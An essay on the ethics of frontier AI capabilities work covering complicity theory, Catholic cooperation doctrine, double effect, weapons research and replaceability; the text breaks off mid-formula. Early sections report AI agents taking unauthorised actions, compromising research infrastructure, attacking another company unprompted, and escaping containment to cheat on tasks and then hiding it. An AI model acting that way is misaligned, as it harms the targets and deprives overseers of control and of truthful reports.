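# The Ethics of Working on Frontier AI Capabilities

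## The choice an AI researcher faces

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training large AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI models do what people intend, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but continued to work there. A month later the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asked researchers who put safety first to quit.

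The ethics of working on frontier AI capabilities concerns whether people who can build the most capable AI systems should do so, and on what terms. Scientists who worked on nuclear and biological weapons faced versions of this question. The AI case differs in that the companies sell the same systems to the public, the hoped-for benefits are very large, and many of the builders openly say the result could be catastrophic.

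A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI models more powerful. Safety work is research, testing or policy work whose main aim is to reduce the harm AI systems may do. A single project can be both, because capabilities work is defined by its effect and safety work by its aim. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, published by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours in 2023 and revised in 2024, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people rate highly. This method gave developers better control over their models, but it also arguably sped up the whole field, because a model that does what people want is worth more.

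### How the work divides

Building a frontier model starts with pretraining. Engineers feed a neural network an enormous quantity of text and other data, and a training program adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Pretraining researchers decide how large the network should be, what data to train it on, how its parts fit together and how to spread the computation over many thousands of chips. Good decisions produce a model with more knowledge and ability before anyone has trained it for a particular use. 80,000 Hours judged that scaling up models in this way probably does more than any other work to hasten AI that could transform society.

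Post-training turns the pretrained network into something people can use. Researchers show it examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. In 2024, 80,000 Hours rated work at this stage as less likely to speed up the field directly. That judgement looks dated, because by 2026 the companies' models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers by themselves. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In response it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026).

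AI researchers spend a growing share of their work on automating the rest of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase in May 2026. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, and the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at both companies still set the research goals. This trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Mowshowitz (2026) interprets reaching that point as Anthropic's core business plan in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public.

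The stages of training are more useful for describing a model than for describing a researcher's job. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks and sorts them into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch AI decided against sorting them by pretraining and post-training because some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, occur in both. A researcher who joins one team may well write tools that several other teams use.

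Safety teams study how to align models with human intentions, try to understand how they work internally, test them for dangerous abilities and draft the company's rules for release. A company can hold back one model because of their findings without slowing its overall work much. In August 2026 OpenAI saw preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and moved work on it to more secure environments. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing given to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent over the next week, but increased use by other models offset about 85 percent of that fall.

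Security staff guard the model's weights, because anyone who steals them has the model. 80,000 Hours guessed that security work does good however responsible the company is, but thought the value of communications work depends on how responsible the company is. Product, sales, fundraising and personnel staff rarely work on training runs, but they bring in the money and people for the next one. For that reason, the same guide counts most jobs at these companies, technical or not, as speeding up AI.

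### Why people disagree about capabilities work

People who think frontier capabilities work is dangerous start from the problem of control. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic studying the oversight of AI models, wrote that nobody can yet align such models reliably and that existing techniques only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". In the summer of 2026, models being tested at Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and then altered their answers to hide it. If models become more capable faster than anyone learns to control them, each advance leaves safety researchers with less of the time they need.

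Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 percent when asked specifically about loss of control. These estimates are judgements that can't be checked against past catastrophes, and they answer somewhat different questions over different periods. Still, they show that putting the risk at around one in ten is not a fringe view among people who work on AI.

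The hopes for frontier AI are just as large. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's legal purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and the company expects great gains in science and healthcare. One of its models found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks of a programme to secure important software, which Anthropic presents as an early sign of how much change even today's models could bring. OpenAI argues that automated research will make advanced intelligence cheap for people everywhere and help solve the alignment problem.

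Some evidence supports that last hope. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on the open safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, for roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and Anthropic has told investors that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are.

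Some people also defend speed on safety grounds. 80,000 Hours sets out the argument that a responsible company at the frontier can set standards that rivals copy, test the most advanced systems and give credible warnings. It adds that if research slows while chips keep accumulating, progress may later come in a more sudden jump. It also discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. Others reject the premise that AI poses a serious danger. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was a prominent sceptic of AI safety when the guide was revised. For someone who shares that view, most of the moral difficulty disappears and capabilities work looks much like other useful engineering.

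### The options

A researcher with an offer from a frontier AI company can accept or decline it. Joining gives access to stronger models, more computing power and more capable colleagues than almost any outside job. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character, as he describes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Declining need not mean leaving the field, because nonprofits, university groups and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also do safety work, though they usually pay less.

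Joining on conditions is an option between those two. An engineer might agree to work on security but not on training, or on training but not on military uses. The engineer will have to defend these conditions after starting the job. 80,000 Hours had heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for risk-reduction roles, and it advises staff to watch for a similar shift toward other work after they start.

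A researcher already working at a lab can stay and press for change, in meetings or, as Marks did, in public under their own name. They can also resign, quietly or with an explanation. Quiet resignation ends their own contribution and spares them a fight, but outsiders learn nothing from it. Leaving quietly has not always been a free choice. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreements existed.

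Coxon chose to explain the resignation in a statement, which Revkin (2026) reposted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. It urges other researchers to "call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning. Staff can also do this together, as more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies did in July 2026 when they signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

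Many careers combine several of these. Joe Benton worked on safety at Anthropic, then left for METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he describes former colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Money also makes leaving harder. Pay packages at these companies usually include shares and often reward staying, and by September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

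### Three kinds of moral reason

Some reasons for or against taking a job concern its consequences. A researcher who decides on this basis should compare how the world is likely to go if they take the post with how it would otherwise go, count the interests of everyone affected, and choose the better prospect. The difference between the two outcomes is the researcher's counterfactual contribution, so a harm that would have occurred anyway counts for little, however closely the researcher was involved in it.

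A duty is something a person owes, such as keeping a promise or warning people of a danger one has created. A constraint rules out certain acts even when they would lead to a better outcome. For example, most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five with the organs. Constraints may be absolute or may give way when enough is at stake. Bengio's statement that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" has the form of an absolute constraint. 80,000 Hours, a guide otherwise focused on impact, supports a milder one. It describes the common-sense case against doing harmful work oneself as strong, even if the work would get done either way.

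Reasons of character or integrity concern what sort of person the researcher is and becomes, and whether the work fits what they believe. Bengio admits to years of "motivated reasoning" about AI risk, believing what allowed him to continue work he loved. 80,000 Hours raises a similar worry about colleagues, whose company can change a person's views as much as their arguments can, but it treats character as part of career capital, a means to doing good later. Integrity can also be a reason when no later good depends on it. A person may refuse to build what they consider reckless because building it would make their stated convictions hollow.

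### The pretraining offer

Suppose a frontier AI company offers a researcher, Ruth, a job in pretraining. She would look for ways to get more capability out of the same chips and data, which is a clear case of capabilities work. Ruth thinks there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI ends in catastrophe, meaning that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. She could do safety work at a nonprofit for much less pay. She believes that if she turns down the job, another qualified candidate will take it.

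Ruth's 10 percent is an estimate of the overall risk. The risk she would add by taking the job must be far smaller, and she cannot measure it, but it could still matter. If her work raised the chance of human extinction by one in a million, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives, given that roughly 8 billion people are alive. If it lowered the chance by the same amount, perhaps by helping a careful company stay ahead of a careless one, the expected saving of 8,000 lives would be a reason to take the job. Ruth does not know whether her work would raise or lower the risk.

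Ruth also knows less than she might think about the other candidate. Benton's former colleagues fear that less conscientious people would replace them, but Ruth believes only that someone would replace her. That person might be slower than she is, or better, or quicker to object when something goes wrong. She also doesn't know how much the nonprofit would lose if she went elsewhere. Even if she knew all this, people whom nobody has asked would still bear the risk, and she would still earn more for making these systems stronger than for making them safe.

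## How far a contributor shares responsibility

If Ruth takes the pretraining job and the company's models later cause great harm, she will be one of many people who made that harm possible. Her share of the responsibility will depend partly on what she does there. Philosophers use the term "complicity" for the responsibility a person bears for a wrong that others carry out, because she contributed to it or participated in it.

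### What complicity covers

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin define complicity broadly. On their view, people are complicit if they voluntarily do something that contributes to another's wrong, and know, or could and should have known, both that it contributes and that the other's act is wrong. Wanting the wrong to succeed makes complicity worse but isn't necessary for it.

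Someone who carries out part of a wrong is more than complicit in it. Lepora and Goodin call such people co-principals and hold each fully responsible for the outcome. The getaway driver is a co-principal in a bank robbery, while a dealer who knowingly sold the gang its car is complicit. This line is hard to draw inside a company, because a company acts only through its staff. If training a certain model is reckless, the person running the training is carrying out the reckless act.

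Benefiting from a wrong is different from contributing to it. A patient who takes a drug discovered with the help of a reckless company's model has benefited from the recklessness and may owe its victims something, but has not contributed to it. A customer whose subscription helps pay for the next training run has contributed, though only a little.

People can also fail to prevent a wrong without contributing to it. An official who could have stopped a training run and did nothing may have neglected a duty. But silence becomes complicity when wrongdoers rely on it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their framework, gives the example of criminals who commit another crime because they know a witness won't report them. In its 2023 guide, 80,000 Hours doubted that the distinction between causing a catastrophe and failing to prevent one matters much for AI, since many value systems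 treat the two as similarly bad. Anyone who accepts constraints on doing harm will disagree, because they think a surgeon should not kill one patient for organs that would save five others.

### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic moral theologians worked out the most detailed older account of helping with a wrong. Barrera (2011), in *The nature of material cooperation and moral complicity*, credits it to Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century theologian. Liguori held that formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's bad will, is always sinful. He allowed material cooperation, in which the helper contributes to the bad act without sharing that will, when the helper's own act is good or morally neutral and the helper has a good enough reason. The reason has to be better when the wrong is graver or the help is closer to it.

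The US Catholic bishops' *Ethical and Religious Directives for Catholic Health Care Services* (2025) extend the term "formal cooperation" to directly participating in a wrong as a means to something else, even without sharing the wrongdoer's intention. This includes authorising the wrong or giving specific directions for it. A manager who privately regrets a reckless training run but signs off on it therefore cooperates formally.

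Responsibility also depends on how close the contributor's help is to the wrong. The encyclopedia entry *Sin, Cooperation in* gives the example of a surgeon performing a sinful operation. The anaesthetist's help is proximate because it is closely connected to the operation itself, while the help of a nurse who prepares the instruments is remote. For material cooperation, the bishops weigh the size of the causal contribution, the seriousness of the wrong and the goods at stake, and accept that people may legitimately disagree about which factors matter most in a given case.

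Catholic moral theologians also warn about "scandal", meaning conduct that leads others to do wrong. An otherwise acceptable partnership between a hospital and a wrongdoer can still persuade people that the wrong itself is acceptable. Similarly, when a well-known safety researcher joins a frontier AI company, students could conclude that the work must be fine.

### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect covers acts that a person expects to have both good and bad results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that the doctrine permits some grave harms as side effects of pursuing a good end but forbids the same harms as a means to that end. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* lists four conditions that Ruth can check her job offer against.

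1. The end must be morally justified. Ruth wants AI to speed up medical research, which is a good end.
2. The means must be justified too. Her means are writing code and running computations, which do no harm in themselves. A critic could say that her real means is exposing everyone to a system nobody can control. But the exposure does nothing to produce the cures, so it fits better as a side effect.
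3. She must not intend the bad result. Ruth dreads a catastrophe. A researcher who hoped that a small disaster would frighten governments into regulating AI would fail here, because that plan needs the harm.
4. The good must be proportionate to the bad. Ruth gets stuck here, because she cannot tell how much risk her own work would add or remove.

Many modern writers merge these conditions into two. According to *Double Effect, Principle or Doctrine of*, an act is permissible if the person does not intend evil as an end or a means and has a proportionate reason for accepting it. The doctrine clearly distinguishes a pilot who bombs civilians to break an enemy's morale from one who bombs a factory and foresees that civilians nearby will die. It is less useful for judging researchers at frontier AI companies. Like the second pilot, almost none of them intend harm, so the whole dispute is about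 whether they have a proportionate reason for accepting it.

Thomistica's *Some Simple Mistakes about Formal Cooperation* (2012) points out that the doctrine applies only to acts that are good or neutral, so it cannot excuse formal cooperation. If a training run is wrong, a manager who authorises it cannot appeal to the diseases the model might cure.

### Taking part in a joint project

Christopher Kutz's account starts with what a group does together, and his main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single airman changed the outcome. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2000) nevertheless treats all of them as implicated in the firestorm because each had a participatory intention, an intention to do his own part in something the group does together.

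Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, sets out the principle that people who intentionally participate in a wrong are accountable for all of it, including what the others do, "independently of the actual difference" each person makes. Kutz applies this to an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them are used to make land mines. The engineer may doubt the company's aims, but takes part in them by continuing to work with it. In another case, Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university lab is funded by the US Defense Department, says, "I only work in the lab." Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

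Pauer-Studer thinks this answer relies too much on psychology, since some people are so good at self-deception that they can go a whole career without connecting their work to its purpose. She asks instead whether a person's description of their job is coherent, given the institution's rules and aims. A basketball player can break a rule now and then, but someone who rejects the rules of the game is not a basketball player. On her approach, someone who spends each day making models stronger cannot coherently claim to have no part in the company's effort to do so, however sincerely they believe it.

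The strongest support for Kutz comes from cases where more people contribute to a harm than are needed to cause it. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, imagines a villain who collects donations to hire an assassin. Hundreds of criminals donate, and the total far exceeds the assassin's fee. No single donation was necessary for the murder, and one donor's money may never have been spent, but that donor still seems liable for murder. Bazargan-Forward thinks Kutz is on the right track, though he would base the liability on authorisation. If someone agrees to act on your behalf towards a goal you set, you can be held responsible for what they foreseeably do in pursuing it.

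Defenders of causal accounts reply that someone can help cause an event without making a difference to whether it happens, and the bombs each crew dropped on Dresden did start fires. They also worry that if causation drops out, nobody can say who shares responsibility for harms that have no organised group behind them. This is a real difficulty in AI, because the companies compete and have no joint plan. Kutz's theory strongly supports giving Ruth a share of responsibility for what her own employer does, but it does little to settle whether she shares responsibility for the race as a whole.

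### Degrees of blame

Kutz's principle tells people whether they are implicated. Lepora and Goodin also offer a way to judge how much. In their formula, blame for complicity depends on four things: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for the contributing act, how much that act contributed, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes it as

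blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

In the formula, responsibility combines voluntariness with knowledge. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal but does not act voluntarily, so the teller's responsibility and blame are both zero. Suppose instead that two people act freely and knowingly, so that each has a responsibility of 1, and that the wrong has a badness of 10. One contributes 0.5 and does not share the purpose, which gives a score of 10 × 0.5 = 5. The other contributes only 0.1 but shares the purpose to a degree of 2, which gives 10 × 0.1 + 2 = 3. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure such things, but they illustrate how sharing the purpose can add to the blame for a small contribution. The formula applies only to people who already meet the minimum conditions for complicity, because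 it would otherwise blame someone who shared the purpose but did nothing.

The size of a contribution depends above all on how essential it was. A person who smuggles a rifle past security for an assassin makes an essential contribution if the killing could not have happened without it in any similar course of events. A backup sniper who never fires is only potentially essential, because the killing would have depended on that sniper in only some of those courses of events. Most engineers at a large company are also only potentially essential, especially if the company could replace them. Lepora and Goodin also give more weight to contributions that come late in the causal chain, are irreversible, or help to make the plan.

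Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin do not think complicity is always wrong. Their book opens with a young soldier asking Lepora, after a medical talk in a war-torn country, whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes. Her answer might have spared his victims disease, but it might also have made her complicit in the rapes. Hugo Slim's review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust. A complicit person "has a case to answer", and sometimes the answer is good enough. Slim notes that some readers will find this too permissive and would rather rule out certain regimes or industries altogether.

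### Forge's case against weapons research

John Forge, a philosopher who works on science and responsibility, would rule one out. Forge (2007), in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, starts from the regrets of Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47 to defend the Soviet Union and lived to see others use it to kill civilians. Forge's argument runs as follows:

1. It is wrong to harm people without justification.
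2. It is also wrong to knowingly provide the means to harm, unless the harm is justified.
3. Weapons researchers knowingly provide those means, because the point of a weapon is to kill and destroy.
4. What they produce is a design, and a design outlives the emergency that led to it. Enthusiasts still build the onager, an ancient catapult, from the original plans.
5. No weapon is defensive by nature, so nothing in the design confines it to justified uses.
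6. Researchers therefore cannot know that the harm their designs do will be justified.

The atomic bomb is his clearest case. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed the Allies to investigate it because he feared that Germany would build one first. By 1945 it was clear that Germany had never had a bomb programme, but the project continued, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japanese cities over the objections of Szilard and other scientists. Today's nuclear arsenals still use one of the project's designs.

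In 2007 Forge made an exception for countries under immediate threat of attack. He wanted scientists to keep the patents, license them only until the danger passed and have the remaining weapons destroyed, though he admitted this might be utopian. But by *The Case Against Weapons Research* (2014), he was arguing that neither defence nor deterrence could justify weapons research.

An obvious objection to Forge is that some weapons protect people. Forge replies that even a missile shield can serve an aggressor, who could strike first and then use it to stop the victim's few remaining missiles. Precision bombs spare a hospital only when the person choosing the target wants to spare it. These examples show that no design can guarantee good use. But Forge must also claim that researchers need such a guarantee, which seems too strong. If Robert Watson-Watt had refused to develop radar for Britain,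 that would also have had consequences nobody could foresee.

Dual-use technology is a harder case for Forge, because the work need not lead to harm. Radar, for example, guides airliners as well as bombers. Forge concedes that the word "knowingly" can cause problems in some cases, though not in a weapons lab, where everyone knows what the product is for. A researcher whose product has large peaceful uses knows only that some people will misuse it. That is a reason to weigh the good uses against the bad ones, as the doctrine of double effect already requires.

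### Is AI more like a weapon or like electricity?

In its ordinary uses, general-purpose AI is much more like electricity than like a weapon. People use the same model to write software, study proteins and commit fraud, just as they use the same current to run hospitals and torture chambers. We don't consider power-station engineers complicit in every crime that uses electricity. Forge's argument against weapons research therefore doesn't apply to most capabilities work, although it would apply to training a model specifically for attacks. One of his points does apply more widely, because a training method or a stolen set of weights can outlast any promise its makers gave about its use.

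The comparison with electricity fails for the danger that worries Ruth most, because electricity does not choose targets. OpenAI's agents attacked another company without anyone telling them to, and if a far more capable model escaped control, there might be no human wrongdoer for its builders to be complicit with. Bazargan-Forward compares someone who asks a friend to commit a murder, with a 60 percent chance that the friend will do it, with someone who builds a killing machine that works 60 percent of the time. He argues that if the victim dies, the person who asked and the person who built the machine are liable on the same basis, because both culpably caused the death. Ruth is not a murderer, because she does not intend anyone's death. But if an uncontrolled model kills people, she cannot treat it as another person whose free choice intervened between her work and the deaths. Her fault,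 if she has one, would be recklessness in building the model, and she would share it with her colleagues as a co-principal.

The staff of an AI company have two wrongs to worry about: misuse by customers and the company's own decision to train a model it may be unable to control.

### Five posts at one company

Suppose the company's next training run is reckless. Five employees know this, work there by choice, and hope nothing goes wrong. The pretraining lead plans and directs the run. The inference engineer makes finished models run faster and more cheaply. The alignment researcher develops training methods that make models do what people intend. The security engineer guards the weights, and the recruiter finds staff for every team.

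80,000 Hours sorts such posts by their likely effect on AI progress. It isn't offering a theory of blame, but its sorting is a useful check on the theories, because it asks what the work does in the world. Scaling comes at the top. The 2023 guide also told readers to avoid work that makes training very large models more efficient, such as improvements to the network's architecture or to the hardware, unless they felt "awesome" about the company being a force for good. The later version applied the same test to business, operations and personnel roles. Applied to the five posts, the accounts come out roughly like this:

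| Post | Catholic cooperation | Kutz | Lepora and Goodin | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining lead | Formal: directs the run | Participant | Most to blame, probably a co-principal | Speeds up AI most |
| Inference engineer | Material, fairly remote from training | Participant | Moderate for training, more for misuse | Speeds up AI through better products |
| Alignment researcher | Material, with a strong reason | Participant | Depends on whether release needs the work | Often reduces risk overall |
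| Security engineer | Material, with a strong reason | Participant | Small contribution, little shared purpose | Probably good at any company |
| Recruiter | Material and remote | Participant | Small contribution, more blame if keen on the goal | Avoid unless the company is trustworthy |

All of them implicate the pretraining lead. The wrong here is recklessness, so the lead can share in it even if nobody at the company wants a catastrophe. Both the company and the lead intend to train the model despite the danger.

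The accounts disagree most about the security engineer. 80,000 Hours favours taking the job at any company, but on Kutz's account "I only guard the weights" is no better an excuse than "I only work in the lab". Lepora and Goodin count the lookout in a bank robbery as a co-principal, and a critic could compare the security engineer to a lookout, since guarding the company lets it keep going. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a lookout protects only the robbers, while a security engineer who stops a criminal gang from stealing a dangerous model also protects the public.

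How much responsibility a recruiter shares depends on whether effects or closeness to the work matters more. A recruiter does not work on models, and each hire freely chooses what to do next, so Liguori would call the recruiter's help remote. But a recruiter who hires ten good pretraining researchers may contribute more to the next model than any one of them.

The inference engineer's share of responsibility depends on the wrong in question. The engineer's work comes after training and contributes to the next training run mainly by bringing in money and freeing chips. But when a customer uses the model for fraud, the engineer's system produces the fraudulent text, months after the pretraining lead's work ended. Lepora and Goodin give more weight to late contributions, so in that case their view would hold the engineer more responsible than the lead.

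On Kutz's theory, all five meet the same threshold for responsibility, so none of them can avoid it by pointing to the others. The theory's weakness is that it also seems to make the company's cook responsible, and few people would blame a cook for a training run. Kutz does allow that what people owe for a shared wrong varies with their position, so the lead may owe the public far more than the recruiter does.

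A critic could say that one person's contribution is tiny. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds about a six-thousandth. The adviser thought that what a safety-minded person could learn on the job would outweigh that contribution. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify unethical acts. The estimate also doesn't fit a pretraining lead, whose role is very different from that of an average conference author. Even a one-in-6,000 share of a very large harm can be serious.

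### Safety work that raises capabilities

The alignment researcher's responsibility is the hardest of the five to judge, because the same result can make a model both safer and more profitable, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance even when it speeds up the field, but says that which research has done so is very controversial. In 2023 it called the distinction between capabilities and safety research "extremely fuzzy" and said that people have a poor record of predicting which research will help with safety. It had asked 22 well-informed people whether those who want to prevent a catastrophe should be open to roles that also advance capabilities, and the eleven who replied disagreed with one another.

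Critics of safety work at AI companies argue that a company under commercial pressure will use any method that improves its product, and will use its safety team to excuse further scaling. Defenders answer that without such methods the company would release models that are harder to control. Each side could be right about different projects. A test that detects deception may delay a release, while a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably may allow the company to sell that model.

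Double effect favours the alignment researcher as long as faster progress is only a side effect of the work. It favours them less if the plan is to make the company richer so it can fund more safety research, because faster progress is then part of the means. But under Lepora and Goodin's test of essentiality, if the company could not release its next model without the researcher's method, the researcher has made an essential contribution to the release, possibly a larger one than the inference engineer's.

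The researcher may still have a good answer, as Lepora did, depending on what the company does once the method works. If the company would have released the model anyway, the method makes a bad decision less dangerous. If it was holding the model back and releases it because the method looks good enough, the researcher has helped cause the release and needs to be confident that the method will hold up.

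## The argument that someone else will do it anyway

An employee can accept some responsibility for a reckless training run and still say that refusing would have changed nothing, because the company would have hired someone else. Companies and states make the same argument about their rivals. The argument's strength depends on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if one refused.

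The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the argument its best-known test in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older man replies that the research will go on without him, and that the job will otherwise go to a contemporary with no scruples who would push it along faster. The older man makes the offer partly out of concern for George's family and partly out of alarm at this rival's zeal.

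### George's integrity

Utilitarians judge an act by how much well-being results from it, so they would tell George to accept. His family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong and traced it to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that if only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George would then be responsible for holding back his rival's zealous research, even though that means doing work he objects to.

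Williams treats George's opposition to these weapons as a commitment, the sort of project around which a person builds a life. If George has to drop it whenever another person's plans change which choice has the best overall outcome, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity. Venkatesh notes in a thesis defending utilitarianism that readers have interpreted the objection in many ways.

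One utilitarian reply is to count George's distress against taking the job. Williams had already rejected this. If accepting is best, then by utilitarian standards George's guilt is a mistake, and in any case it is only one man's unhappiness. The guilt matters because it expresses a judgement that the work is wrong, and counting it only as an unpleasant experience ignores that judgement.

Jonathan Glover, who was more sympathetic to utilitarianism, answered in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) that people can overrule a moral feeling without losing their integrity. Someone revolted by animal experiments, for example, may consider the medical benefits and decide that the first reaction was excessive. Glover also suspected that people who insist on keeping their own hands clean often leave others to bear the consequences.

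Williams replied to this charge in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, arguing that it fits only some refusals. George would be self-indulgent if he cared mainly about being the sort of chemist who refuses, but not if he was thinking about the people the weapons would poison. Even then, as Glover pointed out, we can admire a person's character and still think they made the wrong decision.

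In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill grants Williams's verdict on George but argues that it doesn't apply to people who have no commitment against the job in question, or whose commitment rests on a mistake. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

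Engels's example only partly applies to Ruth. His wages supported the cause he believed in, whereas George's daily work would consist of the thing he opposes. Ruth has to decide whether she objects to the danger to the world or to taking part in recklessness. If she objects to the danger, a job that really reduced it would fit her convictions, but if she objects to taking part, the job would violate them however careful she was.

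### Making no difference

Glover worried that the weapons chemist's argument that someone else will do the work anyway would excuse almost any wrong, even killing for hire, since someone will always be willing to take the job. Yet people who judge acts by their consequences cannot simply dismiss the argument. Glover distinguished it from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

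Glover answers the excuse about size with a story about bandits. A hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later they plan another raid but have moral doubts, so this time each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so the villagers again go hungry, but no villager would notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit claims to have harmed nobody. Glover concludes that each bandit has still taken a whole lunch, because a share of a noticeable harm counts as that fraction of the harm. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

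Derek Parfit made a similar point about benefits in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (1984). A thousand people can each add a pint to a water cart for a thousand wounded men in a desert. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint, which may be too little for him to notice, but everyone should still add theirs. Parfit also warned against ignoring tiny chances when the stakes are high. If each of the many components in every nuclear reactor carried a one-in-a-million risk every day, and engineers ignored such risks, a catastrophe would soon follow. Ruth should therefore take seriously even a one-in-a-million change in the chance of extinction.

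None of this answers the older chemist, who never said that George's contribution would be small. He said that someone else would make it.

A common response is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. Glover thought this response failed, partly because of an argument by the philosopher David Lyons that the question has to describe the act fully. George would then have to ask what would happen if every chemist took such a post whenever someone equally qualified would otherwise take it. That would make no difference, so the response doesn't refute the original argument.

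Glover thought the side effects of refusing were a more promising argument. George could look for more useful research, which his rival might not bother to do. Refusing on principle might make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, while a disappointed applicant would only complain about the job market. Such influence can also build on itself, as when some people stop buying a currency and others then lose confidence in it. If George instead took the job and worked as slowly as he could without getting fired, the constant pretence might spread to the rest of his life. But Glover admitted that these effects are sometimes too weak to justify refusing. A little-known scientist with a large family and hardly any chance of other work, a description that fits George fairly well, might do best to accept.

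Parfit accepted part of the older chemist's reasoning. Suppose you can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and somebody else will certainly save the life if you don't. You should save the arm, because you make a difference only by doing that. But he denied that an act is innocent whenever it makes no difference. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed, neither shot changes the outcome. Both shooters still act wrongly, because together they kill the victim. Parfit defined such a group as the smallest set of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

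If an AI company's chief executive alone could have cancelled the training run, the smallest set under this test contains only the chief executive and leaves Ruth out. That seems too lenient toward the researchers who carried out the run. Parfit also saw a problem when a group has more members than it needs. If five people carry out a rescue that takes four, there is no single smallest set. A company that could lose any one of its researchers and still train the model has the same problem.

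### Putting numbers on the pretraining offer

MacAskill illustrates the basic calculation with Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If her replacement would save nine, her contribution is one life a week. This assumes that the charity would fill the post without her, and it ignores what the replacement does if Sophie takes it. A fuller formula for the counterfactual contribution, C, is

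C = E − pR + D.

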